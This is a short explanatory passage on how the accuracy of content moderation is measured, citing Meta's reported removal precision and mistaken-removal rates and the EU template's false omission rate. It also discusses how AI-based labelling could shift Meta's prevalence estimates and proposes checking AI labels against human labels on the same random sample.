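Checking a random sample of removals gives a better estimate of false alarms. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* puts the precision of the company's removals worldwide at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, and mistaken removals at less than 0.1% of everything posted. The last figure is tiny mainly because Meta removes less than 1% of posts. Neither precision nor the share of mistaken removals includes harmful posts that stayed up.

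The EU template's optional measures include the false omission rate, the share of unflagged items that are harmful. Meta already estimates how common violating content is, but it announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* that it would start using AI tools for this measurement. If the next estimates are lower, the cause could be a drop in violating content or AI tools that label fewer items as violating than people would. Meta could separate the two by having both people and the AI tools label the same random sample.
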